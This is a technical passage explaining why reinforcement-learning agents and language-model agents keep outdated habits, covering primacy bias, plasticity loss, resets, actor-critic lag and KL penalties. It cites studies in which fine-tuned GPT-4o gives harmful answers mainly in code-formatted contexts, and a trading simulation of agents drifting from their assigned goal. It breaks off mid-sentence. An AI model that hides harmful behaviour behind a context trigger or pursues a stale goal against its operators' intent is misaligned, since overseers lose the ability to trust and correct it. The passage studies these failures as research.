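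A model can also learn to limit the old behaviour to certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which is known to make the model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Harmful answers almost disappeared from standard tests, but were ten times as common when the instructions asked for answers in a code format. Even then, only 0.41% of answers were harmful, so the second stage had removed most of the problem.

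Mixing the two kinds of data in a single stage left a much larger exception. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22% of the time when the instructions resembled the code data, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations, so they did little to reduce the bad behaviour in a coding context. The comparison with the corridor is loose, because these models learned by imitating examples instead of from rewards, and their fault was misconduct, not an outdated means.

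Designers want some exceptions. A good corridor agent fetches the key when the treasure is worth 10 and leaves when it is worth 1. But an exception is a problem if it depends on something incidental. Suppose the original corridors all have grey walls, and the retraining corridors, where the treasure is worth 1, all have white walls. An agent that learns to leave whenever the walls are white can earn full reward, but it will still fetch the key in a grey corridor after the treasure there has fallen to 1.

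To prevent this, designers can train the agent on both sizes of treasure with both colours of wall. They can also test the agent by changing one fact at a time. For example, Mishra and colleagues moved the harmful option in the career question from A to B without changing its wording. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of choosing it fell from 84% to zero, which showed that the model was following the option's position, not its content.

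## Why trained networks are slow to revalue: primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Relabelling, fresh searches and varied training all give an agent better targets to learn from. In a table of values, one update can replace an old value with a correct target, but a neural network has to approach the target through many small changes to its weights, and after long training those changes can stop having much effect. Under change A, such a network might still prefer the key over the exit after thousands of updates towards the correct value of 0.81. Researchers call a network's ability to keep learning from new data its plasticity.

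### Damage from early training

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences, which damages the rest of training. To show how severe the damage can be, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses a replay buffer and normally makes one update per step. In one version, they paused after the first 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

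The researchers also tested whether a damaged agent performs poorly only because its bad behavior leaves it without good data. They took another poorly performing agent, which made nine updates per step, and gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized copy. The copy improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough, but the old network could not learn from them. This control doesn't show that the agent with 100,000 early updates had collected equally useful data.

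An ordinary replay buffer adds to the bias. If an agent keeps every transition and samples them evenly, it replays the early ones more because they are in the buffer longer. Over a million steps, the agent replays its 1,000th transition about ten times as often as its 500,000th.

### Loss of plasticity over long training

Later research has looked beyond early overfitting. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define the loss of plasticity by comparison with a fresh network:

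$$\text{loss of plasticity} = c\big(O(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - c\big(O(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

Here θ stands for a network's weights, O for training on the new task, and c for the error that remains afterwards. A positive result means the old network is a worse starting point than random weights.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the effect over thousands of tasks. In each task, they trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. The tasks did not get harder, and forgetting cannot explain the decline because each test covered only the current task.

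They then trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. They used PPO, which learns from fresh experience rather than a long-term replay buffer. The ant walked well until the first change in friction and then got steadily worse. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent can therefore lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment, because its own changing policy keeps altering the data it learns from.

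### Four signs of lost plasticity

Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, no gradient passes through it and its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it output zero on all of 2,000 random images. On a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way, up to 25% of the units died. With Adam, the usual optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, the share reached about 60%. A less strict measure counts a unit as dormant if its average activity, divided by the average for its layer, is below a threshold.

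Weights also tend to grow during long training, which researchers track by averaging the weights' absolute values. Large weights can make the error surface steep in some directions and flat in others, so no single step size suits every direction and learning slows.

The network's features can become redundant as well. A value network usually computes a value as a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. Effective rank estimates how many independent features that layer provides:

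$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where p_k is the share of the k-th singular value, which measures how strongly the features vary in one independent direction. Four equal directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Suppose the corridor agent can see the treasure from the entrance, and half the corridors hold a treasure of 10 and half a treasure of 1. If the network's features no longer distinguish the two kinds of corridor, its best single estimate of the value of fetching the key is the average of the training targets, 8.1 and 0.81, which is 4.46. The agent then fetches the key in both kinds of corridor, although every training target is correct.

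Finally, the error surface can become sharp, so that an ordinary step overshoots the low point. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Klein and colleagues review an Atari experiment in which an optimizer that seeks flatter regions greatly reduced sharpness. Periodically resetting the network left the surface much sharper but earned more reward, so sharpness cannot be the only cause of lost plasticity.

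These signs often appear together. In the digit tasks, dead units became more common, weights grew and effective rank fell as accuracy declined. But Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without noticeably worsening any of the three measures. Networks trained with another method kept almost all their plasticity despite having a lower effective rank than ordinarily trained networks. The measures are useful warnings, but comparing a network with a fresh one is a more direct test of its ability to learn.

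### Resets

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to replace the weights of the last few layers with new random ones at fixed intervals, keep the replay buffer and continue training. They reset only the final layer of SPR, an Atari agent, and the last three of seven layers of DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images. SAC learned from direct readings of the robot's state and had a small network, so they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps.

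| Agent | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, on 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, on robot control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, on robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

Performance falls after each reset. On one running task, SAC recovered within a few thousand steps. It made 32 updates per step, so 3,000 steps of recovery would take 96,000 updates. Nikishin and colleagues point out that resets don't change the total number of updates, but the agent spends some of those updates relearning what it already knew. It also acts badly until it recovers, which could matter a great deal outside a simulation. They suggest training the new network on stored data before it acts, or blending its actions with the old agent's for a while. Performance suffered badly when the replay buffer was emptied too, so the quick recovery depends on stored experience.

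### Gentler remedies

Shrink-and-perturb mixes the old weights with fresh random weights ψ:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\psi$$

With α at 0.8, each old weight keeps 80% of its size. Ten applications with no training in between would leave 11%. Klein and colleagues note that this method also suits agents without a replay buffer, which could not easily recover from a full reset. An α that is too high may not restore enough plasticity, and one that is too low erases useful knowledge. Dohare and colleagues used a version that shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little noise at every update. It almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the digit tasks, but too much noise made that loss much worse and too little had no effect.

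Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, resets single units instead of whole layers:

1. After each update, it calculates how much each unit contributes, by multiplying the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It keeps a running average of this figure.
2. It exempts recently reset units, which need time to become useful.
3. Among the rest, it occasionally selects the unit with the lowest contribution. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one every 200 updates.
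4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no effect until training finds a use for it.

When a task grew gradually from five kinds of object to 100, an ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed this gap. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving throughout 50 million steps. But it needs extra computation and memory to track every unit.

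Continual backpropagation is also limited as a way to revalue, because it spares the units that contribute most, which probably include those behind the key's firmly learned value of 8.1. It can supply fresh capacity for learning the new value, but the agent still needs correct targets to lower the old one.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the inputs to a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. This helps keep units from getting stuck at zero. Klein and colleagues report consistent benefits in reinforcement learning, including fewer dormant units and smaller gradients. Dohare and colleagues tested a different method, online normalization, on the digit tasks. It helped at first but later did worse than ordinary training.

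A penalty on large weights is even easier to add. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning*, Karasahin, Wu and Kocer (2025) trained a simulated drone to hover while the wind changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO's performance collapsed after about 10 million steps, and it succeeded in 30% of the final tests. Adding the penalty raised this to 88%. On the ant task, however, the penalty used alone kept the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour.

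### More updates per real step

Dyna, Reanalyse and relabelling all speed up revaluation by making more updates between real steps. But performance suffers if the number of updates per step, called the replay ratio, is too high. *AltNet* (2025) reports that SAC improved when the ratio rose from 1 to 8, but did much worse at 32.

D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* that each update uses up some of the network's ability to learn. At a high replay ratio (many updates per environment step), the network loses this ability before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore reset the network more often as the ratio rose, which made it worthwhile to use about ten times as many updates as usual. Nikishin and colleagues had already found that resets helped most at high ratios, more than doubling SAC's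 performance at 32 updates per step.

Resetting SAC every 200,000 steps with 32 updates per step allows 6.4 million updates between resets. With 128 updates per step, the agent would have to reset every 50,000 steps to keep that total the same. If each recovery still took 3,000 steps, the share of time spent recovering would rise from 1.5% to 6%. An agent that revalues more often in the background may therefore have to reset more often, causing more frequent lapses in behaviour.

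Klein and colleagues think a high replay ratio worsens the loss of plasticity but is probably not its main cause, since agents with ordinary ratios also lose plasticity. Resets may not be enough to solve the problem. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that frequent resets can even worsen the primacy bias, and tests a replay scheme that gradually gives old experience less weight.

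### What a reset removes and what the buffer puts back

A full reset removes the stored values, the policy and the network's features, but leaves the replay buffer and any separate reward model unchanged. If most of the buffer dates from before change A, a fresh network trained on it relearns the key's outdated value. If the agent relabels the buffer first, the network learns the correct value of 0.81.

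If the reward model wrongly rewards picking up the key, the new network learns that error again too.

Under change B, a reset could help by accident. The new random weights might give the direct walk a high value, so the agent would try it and find the door open. Klein and colleagues mention such exploration as a possible extra benefit of resets. But if the buffer still holds failed attempts from when the door was locked, training on them soon makes fetching the key look better again.

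### Three causes of the same behaviour

An agent that keeps fetching a useless key may have lost the ability to learn, but forgetting or a lack of contrary evidence can produce the same behaviour.

| | Inability to learn | Forgetting | No contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor | All targets for fetching the key are 0.81, but its value stays near 8.1 | The key's value is correct, but the network has lost the value of 2 for leaving | The door is open, but the agent has never tried the direct walk |
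| A fresh network trained on the same data | Learns the correct value | Recovers the lost value only if the old records remain | Also has no evidence about the direct walk |
| Main remedy | Restore plasticity | Keep old records in training | Collect new experience |

The agents that Brown and Young trained on one goal and then another belong in the last column, because the second stage gave them no evidence against the first goal. Policy-gradient training can also be slow to unlearn an action for reasons specific to that method, even when the network can still learn.

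A method called plasticity injection can help to identify the cause without discarding what the network knows. It freezes the old output layers h_θ and adds two identical copies of a fresh set, one trainable and one frozen:

$$Q = h_{\theta} + h_{\theta_1} - h_{\theta_2}$$

At first the two fresh sets cancel out, so the key keeps its value of 8.1. The trainable set θ₁ then has to learn a correction of −7.29 to bring the total to 0.81. If the agent improves substantially after the injection, lost plasticity was limiting it; otherwise, the problem may be the training data.

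### Language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters started getting worse only after the seventh. The largest model at first learned Vietnamese more easily as training went on, but eventually got worse too.

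Larger models lasted longer, but a model ten times the size lasted less than ten times as long. Models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed the languages instead of presenting them in turn. Current commercial models are far larger than any in this experiment, so the results give little indication of when those models would begin to decline.

Primacy bias can also arise during fine-tuning. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) repeated Nikishin and colleagues' early-training experiment on a language model, training it 200 times on one small batch before normal training, and found lasting damage.

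Developers often train a language model to imitate worked examples before they use reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested whether too much imitation makes the reinforcement learning less effective. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then used the same reinforcement learning on both versions. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

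| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partial restoration | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The version with 32 passes started with a higher score but gained less. Its gradients were larger during reinforcement learning, yet its weights changed less. To restore its plasticity, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original base model. They then restored the base values of the small set of units that contributed most to its overconfident predictions.

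The restoration resembles shrink-and-perturb, but moves the weights towards an earlier model instead of random values. It cut the score almost in half, but reinforcement learning then more than reversed the drop. The final score was only half a point higher than with two passes of imitation, so stopping that stage earlier would have worked nearly as well. The method would also restore any unwanted behaviours of the base model.

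*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers hardly changed the models' internal features. A straight-line extrapolation from the starting weights closely predicted the trained models' outputs, but failed badly for models trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning mostly improved performance on problems the models could already solve fairly often. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the primacy bias, but a weak training signal may also contribute, since a model that rarely solves a problem is rarely rewarded for it.

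They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on easy and hard problems. After 512 steps, they measured the share of test problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. On an olympiad-level benchmark, training on hard problems raised this share from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. After 2,048 steps on hard problems, the overall share fell because the model forgot how to solve easier problems, even as it kept getting better at those the original could not solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise attributes the loss of solvable problems to interference, in which training on some problems harms performance on others. Keeping the easier problems in the training data might prevent this kind of loss, but resetting weights would not.

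## Why correcting the value estimate may not correct the policy

In an actor-critic system, a critic that can still learn may correctly lower the value of fetching the key to 0.81, but the actor may keep fetching it. The corrected critic changes the actor's preferences only through further updates, which can be tiny when the actor has almost stopped taking the better action.

### How a critic trains an actor

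*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the two basic updates. After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

It moves the critic's estimate V(s) a fraction of this error, and changes the actor's parameters θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. An action becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

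The actor lags behind the critic partly by design. According to the survey, the first convergence proof for actor-critic methods with approximate values required the critic to learn much faster than the actor.

When the critic is correct, fetching the key also produces almost no negative error. Suppose that under change A all the critic's values are right, but the actor still leaves on only 0.1% of visits. The entrance is then worth 0.811 and fetching the key 0.81, so a trip to the key room gives an error of about −0.001. The agent gets a large error, about 1.19, only on the rare visits when it leaves.

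*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) analyses a simple method in which the actor's preference for an action is the sum of the critic's past estimates for that action, multiplied by a step size. Correcting the critic changes the terms added from then on but leaves the earlier ones in place. In the corridor, before change A, the critic's estimate for fetching was 6.1 higher than its estimate for leaving. After the change, the estimate for leaving is 1.19 higher. If the actor made 100 updates at the entrance before the change, it must make 513 after it to bring the two preferences level.

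*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports that the performance of agents that learn from fixed data sets often depended less on the quality of the learned values than on how the designers derived a policy from those values and how well that policy handled new states.

### The gradient for a neglected action

Most actors with a limited set of actions turn preferences into probabilities with the softmax function. For leaving (L) and fetching (F), the probability of leaving is

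$$p = \frac{e^{\theta_L}}{e^{\theta_L}+e^{\theta_F}}$$

The expected value at the entrance is J = pQ(L) + (1 − p)Q(F). The derivative of p with respect to θ_L is p(1 − p), so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_L} = p(1-p)\,\big[Q(L)-Q(F)\big]$$

The derivative for θ_F has the same size and the opposite sign. Under change A the bracket is 2 − 0.81 = 1.19, but the factor in front of it is close to p when leaving is rare. The table shows the result for a step size of 1, a perfect critic and exact gradients.

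| Probability of leaving at the change | Gradient | Updates until the agent leaves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.012 | About 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.0012 | About 430 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | About 4,200 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability makes the delay roughly ten times as long. The actor learned the habit much faster because the difference in value was 6.1 while the treasure was worth 10, instead of 1.19. It went from an even choice to leaving on 0.1% of visits in about 80 updates.

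### Unlearning takes longer than learning

The delay occurs even when the new difference is as large as the old one. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, considered a single choice between two actions worth 1 and 0. They trained the policy for n updates, then swapped the two values. With the policy gradient, returning to the starting policy always takes more than n further updates. Each update towards an action makes the next gradient smaller, so the first steps back are smaller than the last steps forward.

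They compared this with a cross-entropy update, which treats the critic's best action as the correct answer in a classification problem:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a = a_{\text{best}}] - \pi(a)\big)$$

Here η is the step size, and **1** is 1 for the best action and 0 for the others. The less likely the best action is, the larger the step. Returning to the starting policy takes at most

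$$2 + \frac{1}{\eta}\log(1+2\eta n)$$

updates. For n = 1,000 and η = 1, the bound is 9.6, so nine updates are enough, whereas the policy gradient needs more than 1,000. In the corridor, an actor that leaves on 0.1% of visits would take four cross-entropy updates to make leaving the likelier choice, compared with about 430 for the policy gradient.

Many systems reduce the step size during training, which delays unlearning further. If the step size falls with the square root of the number of updates, the policy gradient needs at least 2,875 updates to undo 1,000, while the cross-entropy update needs at most 447 when the initial step size is 1. Unlearning also slows in states that the agent visits less and less often, because they receive a shrinking share of the updates. Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore recommend a constant step size and some training on states that the current policy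 seldom visits.

### Delays along a chain of decisions

A critic usually estimates the value of the current policy, including its mistakes, so an outdated choice late in a chain can make the right choice look wrong earlier on. In the lobby with the coin worth 1, walking on to the entrance is worth only about 0.73 after change A while the actor there still fetches the key. A perfectly accurate critic therefore trains the actor in the lobby to take the coin. Walking on becomes the better choice only when the actor at the entrance leaves on more than 25% of its visits, and by then the lobby actor has to unlearn taking the coin. Each time it takes the coin, there is also one fewer visit to the entrance, where the original habit needs correcting.

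Laroche and Tachet des Combes worked out an extreme version, in which the values at each decision favor the right action only after the next decision has changed. For n decisions, the policy gradient then needs at least 2^(n−1) updates, or 512 for ten decisions. They call this a thought experiment and say it exaggerates the problem, since real updates don't spread this way and the example needs enormous rewards.

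Their experiments support the milder claim. On a chain where the agent could jump off at any point for a small reward or walk to the end for a larger one, the policy gradient took much longer than the cross-entropy update to find the full walk, and the gap was clear on longer chains. The agents had first learned to jump off, so they had to unlearn that choice state by state.

### When the habit first grows stronger

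With more than two actions, a correct critic can even strengthen the old habit for a while. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gradient for each action is its probability times its advantage (how far its value exceeds the policy's average). A common action with a small advantage can therefore be reinforced more than a rare action with a large one.

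Suppose the corridor also has an empty cupboard, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Under change A, the actor fetches the key on 98.9% of visits, enters the cupboard on 1% and leaves on 0.1%. The cupboard pulls the average down to 0.803, so fetching the key, at 0.81, is slightly better than average. The gradient is 0.0068 for fetching the key and 0.0012 for leaving, so the preference for the key grows nearly six times as fast and the probability of leaving falls at first. This happens whenever the actor is at least about three times as likely to enter the cupboard as to leave.

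Mei and colleagues proved that, from some starting policies, the time to escape such a trap is at least inversely proportional to the probability of the best action. With exact gradients, the policy eventually escapes, but in their tests with six actions, runs from bad starting points took many orders of magnitude longer than runs from good ones.

Mei and Osband (2026) found in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 updates to escape from a bad start in a choice among three actions. They also trained a neural network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Over 100 runs at each setting, the final error rose steadily with the length of the initial training.

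The alternative rule, which *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) introduced, gives each update a weight that depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). Rare actions that turn out well count for more than rare actions that turn out badly. With this rule, the final error hardly depended on the length of the initial training. Both rules started from networks prepared in the same way, so the networks could still learn, and lost plasticity cannot fully explain why the ordinary rule failed.

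The remedy is sometimes unsafe. Mei and Osband constructed an example in which one parameter controls the same action in two equally common situations. The action gives a reward of 10 in one situation and −100 in the other. The ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the action, but the weighted rule discounts the rare losses and can settle on taking it about 12% of the time.

### A penalty for leaving the old policy

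More updates do not always help. Developers who train language models from human feedback commonly penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. If the reference policy already has the habit, the penalty makes the habit harder to remove.

With penalty weight β, the agent maximizes expected value minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from the reference. The best policy under this objective is

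$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

Mei and colleagues give the same formula for a related method that measures distance from the previous policy. Under change A, leaving is better by 1.19, so the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of leaving by e raised to 1.19/β. The table uses a reference policy that leaves with a probability of 0.001.

| Penalty weight β | Best policy's probability of leaving |
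|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% |

The changeover happens at a weight of about 0.17. Above it, an agent with a perfect critic and unlimited training still fetches the key most of the time, because doing so is optimal for the objective it was given. At a weight of 1, it earns an average of 0.814 per visit out of a possible 2. The same weight does much less harm if the reference has no habit: with a reference that leaves half the time, the best policy leaves on 77% of visits.

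Refreshing the reference after each round, as Ackermann and colleagues did, keeps the agent from getting stuck permanently. At a weight of 1, each round would multiply the odds of leaving by 3.3, so the agent would leave on most visits after six rounds. The penalty would then slow the correction without preventing it. But a moving reference gives less protection against errors in the reward, and that protection is usually the reason for having a penalty.

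### Missing evidence and missing critics

So far we have assumed that the critic correctly estimates the value of leaving as 2. If the agent never leaves, the critic may not have a good estimate of that value, and even an actor that followed the critic perfectly would still be stuck. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes this deadlock in actor-critic agents that settle too early on a single action.

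Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, add that when a policy is nearly fixed, the usual update nearly vanishes on every trip, even when rewards are noisy, so the policy also loses the random variation that might change it. They propose changing only the preference for the action taken, by the difference between its return and the critic's estimate of the average. This did as well as the usual update or better in their tests, which included tasks that changed during learning.

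With this method, the order of corrections matters. Suppose the actor leaves on 0.1% of visits, and the critic's estimate at the entrance is still 8.1 when a trip returns 0.81. With a step size of 1, the preference for fetching falls by 7.29, and the agent now leaves on 59% of visits. If Dyna or relabelling had already corrected the critic, the prediction error would be close to zero, so the same trip would barely change the preference and the agent would still leave on only about 0.1% of visits.

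Some training methods for language models have no critic. Group relative policy optimization, for instance, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. It has no cached value to refresh, so updating the reward model changes behaviour only through the scores of new responses. If a corridor agent trained this way has a 0.001 probability of leaving on each attempt, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a departure. In all other groups, every attempt scores the same, so the policy doesn't change. Larger groups help, but with 64 attempts, only 6% of groups will contain a departure.

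### Habits without values

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig used computer simulations to develop a theory, proposing that some human and animal habits do not depend on stored values. Shenhav explains in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that, on this view, repeating an action is enough to make it more likely. If so, relearning the value of an outcome may not be enough to change a habit.

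A simple version stores a habit strength between 0 and 1. Whenever the corridor agent fetches the key, the strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1, whether the treasure was worth 10 or 1. Under change A, each disappointing trip therefore makes the habit slightly stronger. The strength falls only when the agent does something else, and if it starts close to 1, the agent must do so seven times to bring it below a half. By contrast, when an actor with a correct critic chooses between two actions, its habit weakens on average, even if slowly.

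Two studies from 2025 support a learning process of this kind. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, recorded dopamine in mice that had to go left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine release followed movements and shrank as the action became more predictable from the sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. When the researchers stimulated this dopamine release during a choice, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after that sound, which shows that the signal can cause repetition and does not merely accompany it.

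*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the data sets, participants learned by trial and error which of three actions was correct for each of two to six pictures. They avoided repeating their mistakes when there were few pictures but largely lost this ability with six, and in two data sets their late errors tended to be ones they had made before. The best-fitting model combined a fast working memory, which used the outcomes, with a slow process that tracked how often a person had chosen each action, whatever the result.

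The two parts of the model can learn a good policy only together, because working memory steers early choices towards the right action and the slow process then makes those choices stable. Greenstreet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about mice, using a model that combines reward errors and action errors. If this is right, a person may know that an action no longer brings a reward and still have to practise an alternative. However, the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, and neither study tested whether long-standing habits survive a change in the value of their outcome.

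Imitation learning is the closest machine counterpart, since it makes demonstrated actions more likely regardless of their consequences. Training an agent on recordings of its own past trips would reinforce the key habit, even if the corridor's designers had relabelled every reward.

### Making the actor follow the critic

Designers can avoid the delay by letting the agent choose actions directly from the critic's values. This is practical when there are few actions, but harder when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, or very numerous, such as a language model's possible responses.

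The cross-entropy update keeps the actor but makes it follow the critic quickly. It can temporarily lower the policy's value. Laroche and Tachet des Combes fixed this with a modified version that reduces the preferences for the other actions equally. The cross-entropy update also ignores how much better the best action is, so an advantage of 0.01 that comes from noise in the critic has the same effect as a real one of 1.19. In random environments with 100 states, both versions did worst of the methods tested unless half their updates used data from a separate exploring policy. Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested only small environments and left neural networks for later work.

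Retraining the policy from fresh searches, as MuZero Reanalyse does, also gives it a direct target. If the search favours leaving, the update towards leaving does not shrink because the old policy gave that action a low probability. This helps only if the search tries leaving, which a search guided by the old policy may not do.

Keeping the policy somewhat random is a preventive measure. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes how soft actor-critic does this by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A corridor agent that still left on 1% of visits would need about 47 policy-gradient updates after change A instead of 430. But a fixed bonus that suits large rewards can be too strong for small ones. Holding departures at 1% while the treasure is worth 10 takes an entropy weight of about 1.33 and reduces the average reward by only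 0.06 per visit. After change A, the best policy with the same bonus leaves on 71% of visits and averages a reward of about 1.65 per visit instead of 2. Designers would have to lower the weight once the agent had adapted.

Actor-critic methods also have some built-in randomness. Hu and colleagues proved that their simple method, without any bonus, stays fairly close to the most random of the optimal policies. This helps keep variety among equally good actions, but it does little to keep the agent trying the exit while the treasure is worth 10, because fetching the key is then the only optimal choice.

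Resetting the actor while keeping the critic removes the habit directly. If the new actor starts from an even choice, six policy-gradient updates would raise its probability of leaving above 90%. Like other resets, this makes the agent behave badly for a while. It also leaves in place a penalty tied to an old reference policy, which would pull the new actor back towards the key.

An actor that follows its critic closely inherits the critic's errors. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, trained a network to imitate a hand-built controller for drug doses in a simulated tumour. The imitator cured the tumour in all 30 test runs. When they trained it further with soft actor-critic, the cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates at all five entropy settings. A penalty for departing from the imitated policy did not prevent this at any of three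 strengths. Along the controller's successful path, the critic assigned the higher value to the failed policy's dose in 96% of states.

Dimitrov and Spigler say this is consistent with a bad critic dragging the policy away but does not prove it. The actor in this experiment set a continuous dose and could follow the slope of the critic's estimates, so it did not face the vanishing gradient of a rarely chosen action. The experiment shows that when the actor responds quickly, there may be little time to notice a mistaken critic. In the corridor, the four cross-entropy updates that break the key habit under change A would also make an agent abandon a treasure still worth 10 if its critic wrongly valued the exit at 9.

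## Language-model agents that keep pursuing a finished subgoal

An agent built on a language model usually has no table of values and no critic. A scaffold, the program around the model, stores the agent's goal, plan and notes and calls the model at every step. On each call the model receives a context, which consists of standing instructions (the system prompt) followed by a record of what the agent has done and seen. The model outputs the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the record. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

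In a language-model agent, the counterpart of a cached value is mostly text in the context. Suppose a corridor agent wrote the plan "fetch the key, then open the door" when the treasure was worth 10. Under change A, the agent can read in a single step that the treasure is now worth 1, instead of needing three trips to learn it. But the old plan is still in the context, along with a record of every earlier trip. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after thirty records of fetching the key, another fetch is a likely continuation. The weights may also hold a general association between keys and progress, learned in training.

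In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe goal drift as occurring when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent's first search about a film identifies the actress it needs for the next part of a question, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

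### A temporary profit goal

Arike and colleagues tested this with a stock-trading simulation in which the agent manages a portfolio at a fictional investment fund. Under its system prompt, the agent's goal is to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, but it must first maximize returns until the whole fund manages $5 billion, because a fund of that size could take part in large environmental investments. Profit is therefore a means to the environmental goal. Once the fund reaches $5 billion, the agent should put all new money into low-emission companies and sell its high-emission stocks.

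Each step is one quarter of trading. High-emission stocks typically grow by 8% or more a quarter and low-emission ones by less than 2%, so no purchase serves both goals. The agent isn't told when the switch happens and has to look up the fund's size itself. The researchers set the fund in advance to reach $5 billion after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters. By then the record averaged between about 2,900 and 90,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They made sure the agent ended the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in high-profit stocks, then ran the simulation for ten more quarters.

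They scored drift in two ways, both against a baseline agent that had only the emissions goal and started with no holdings:

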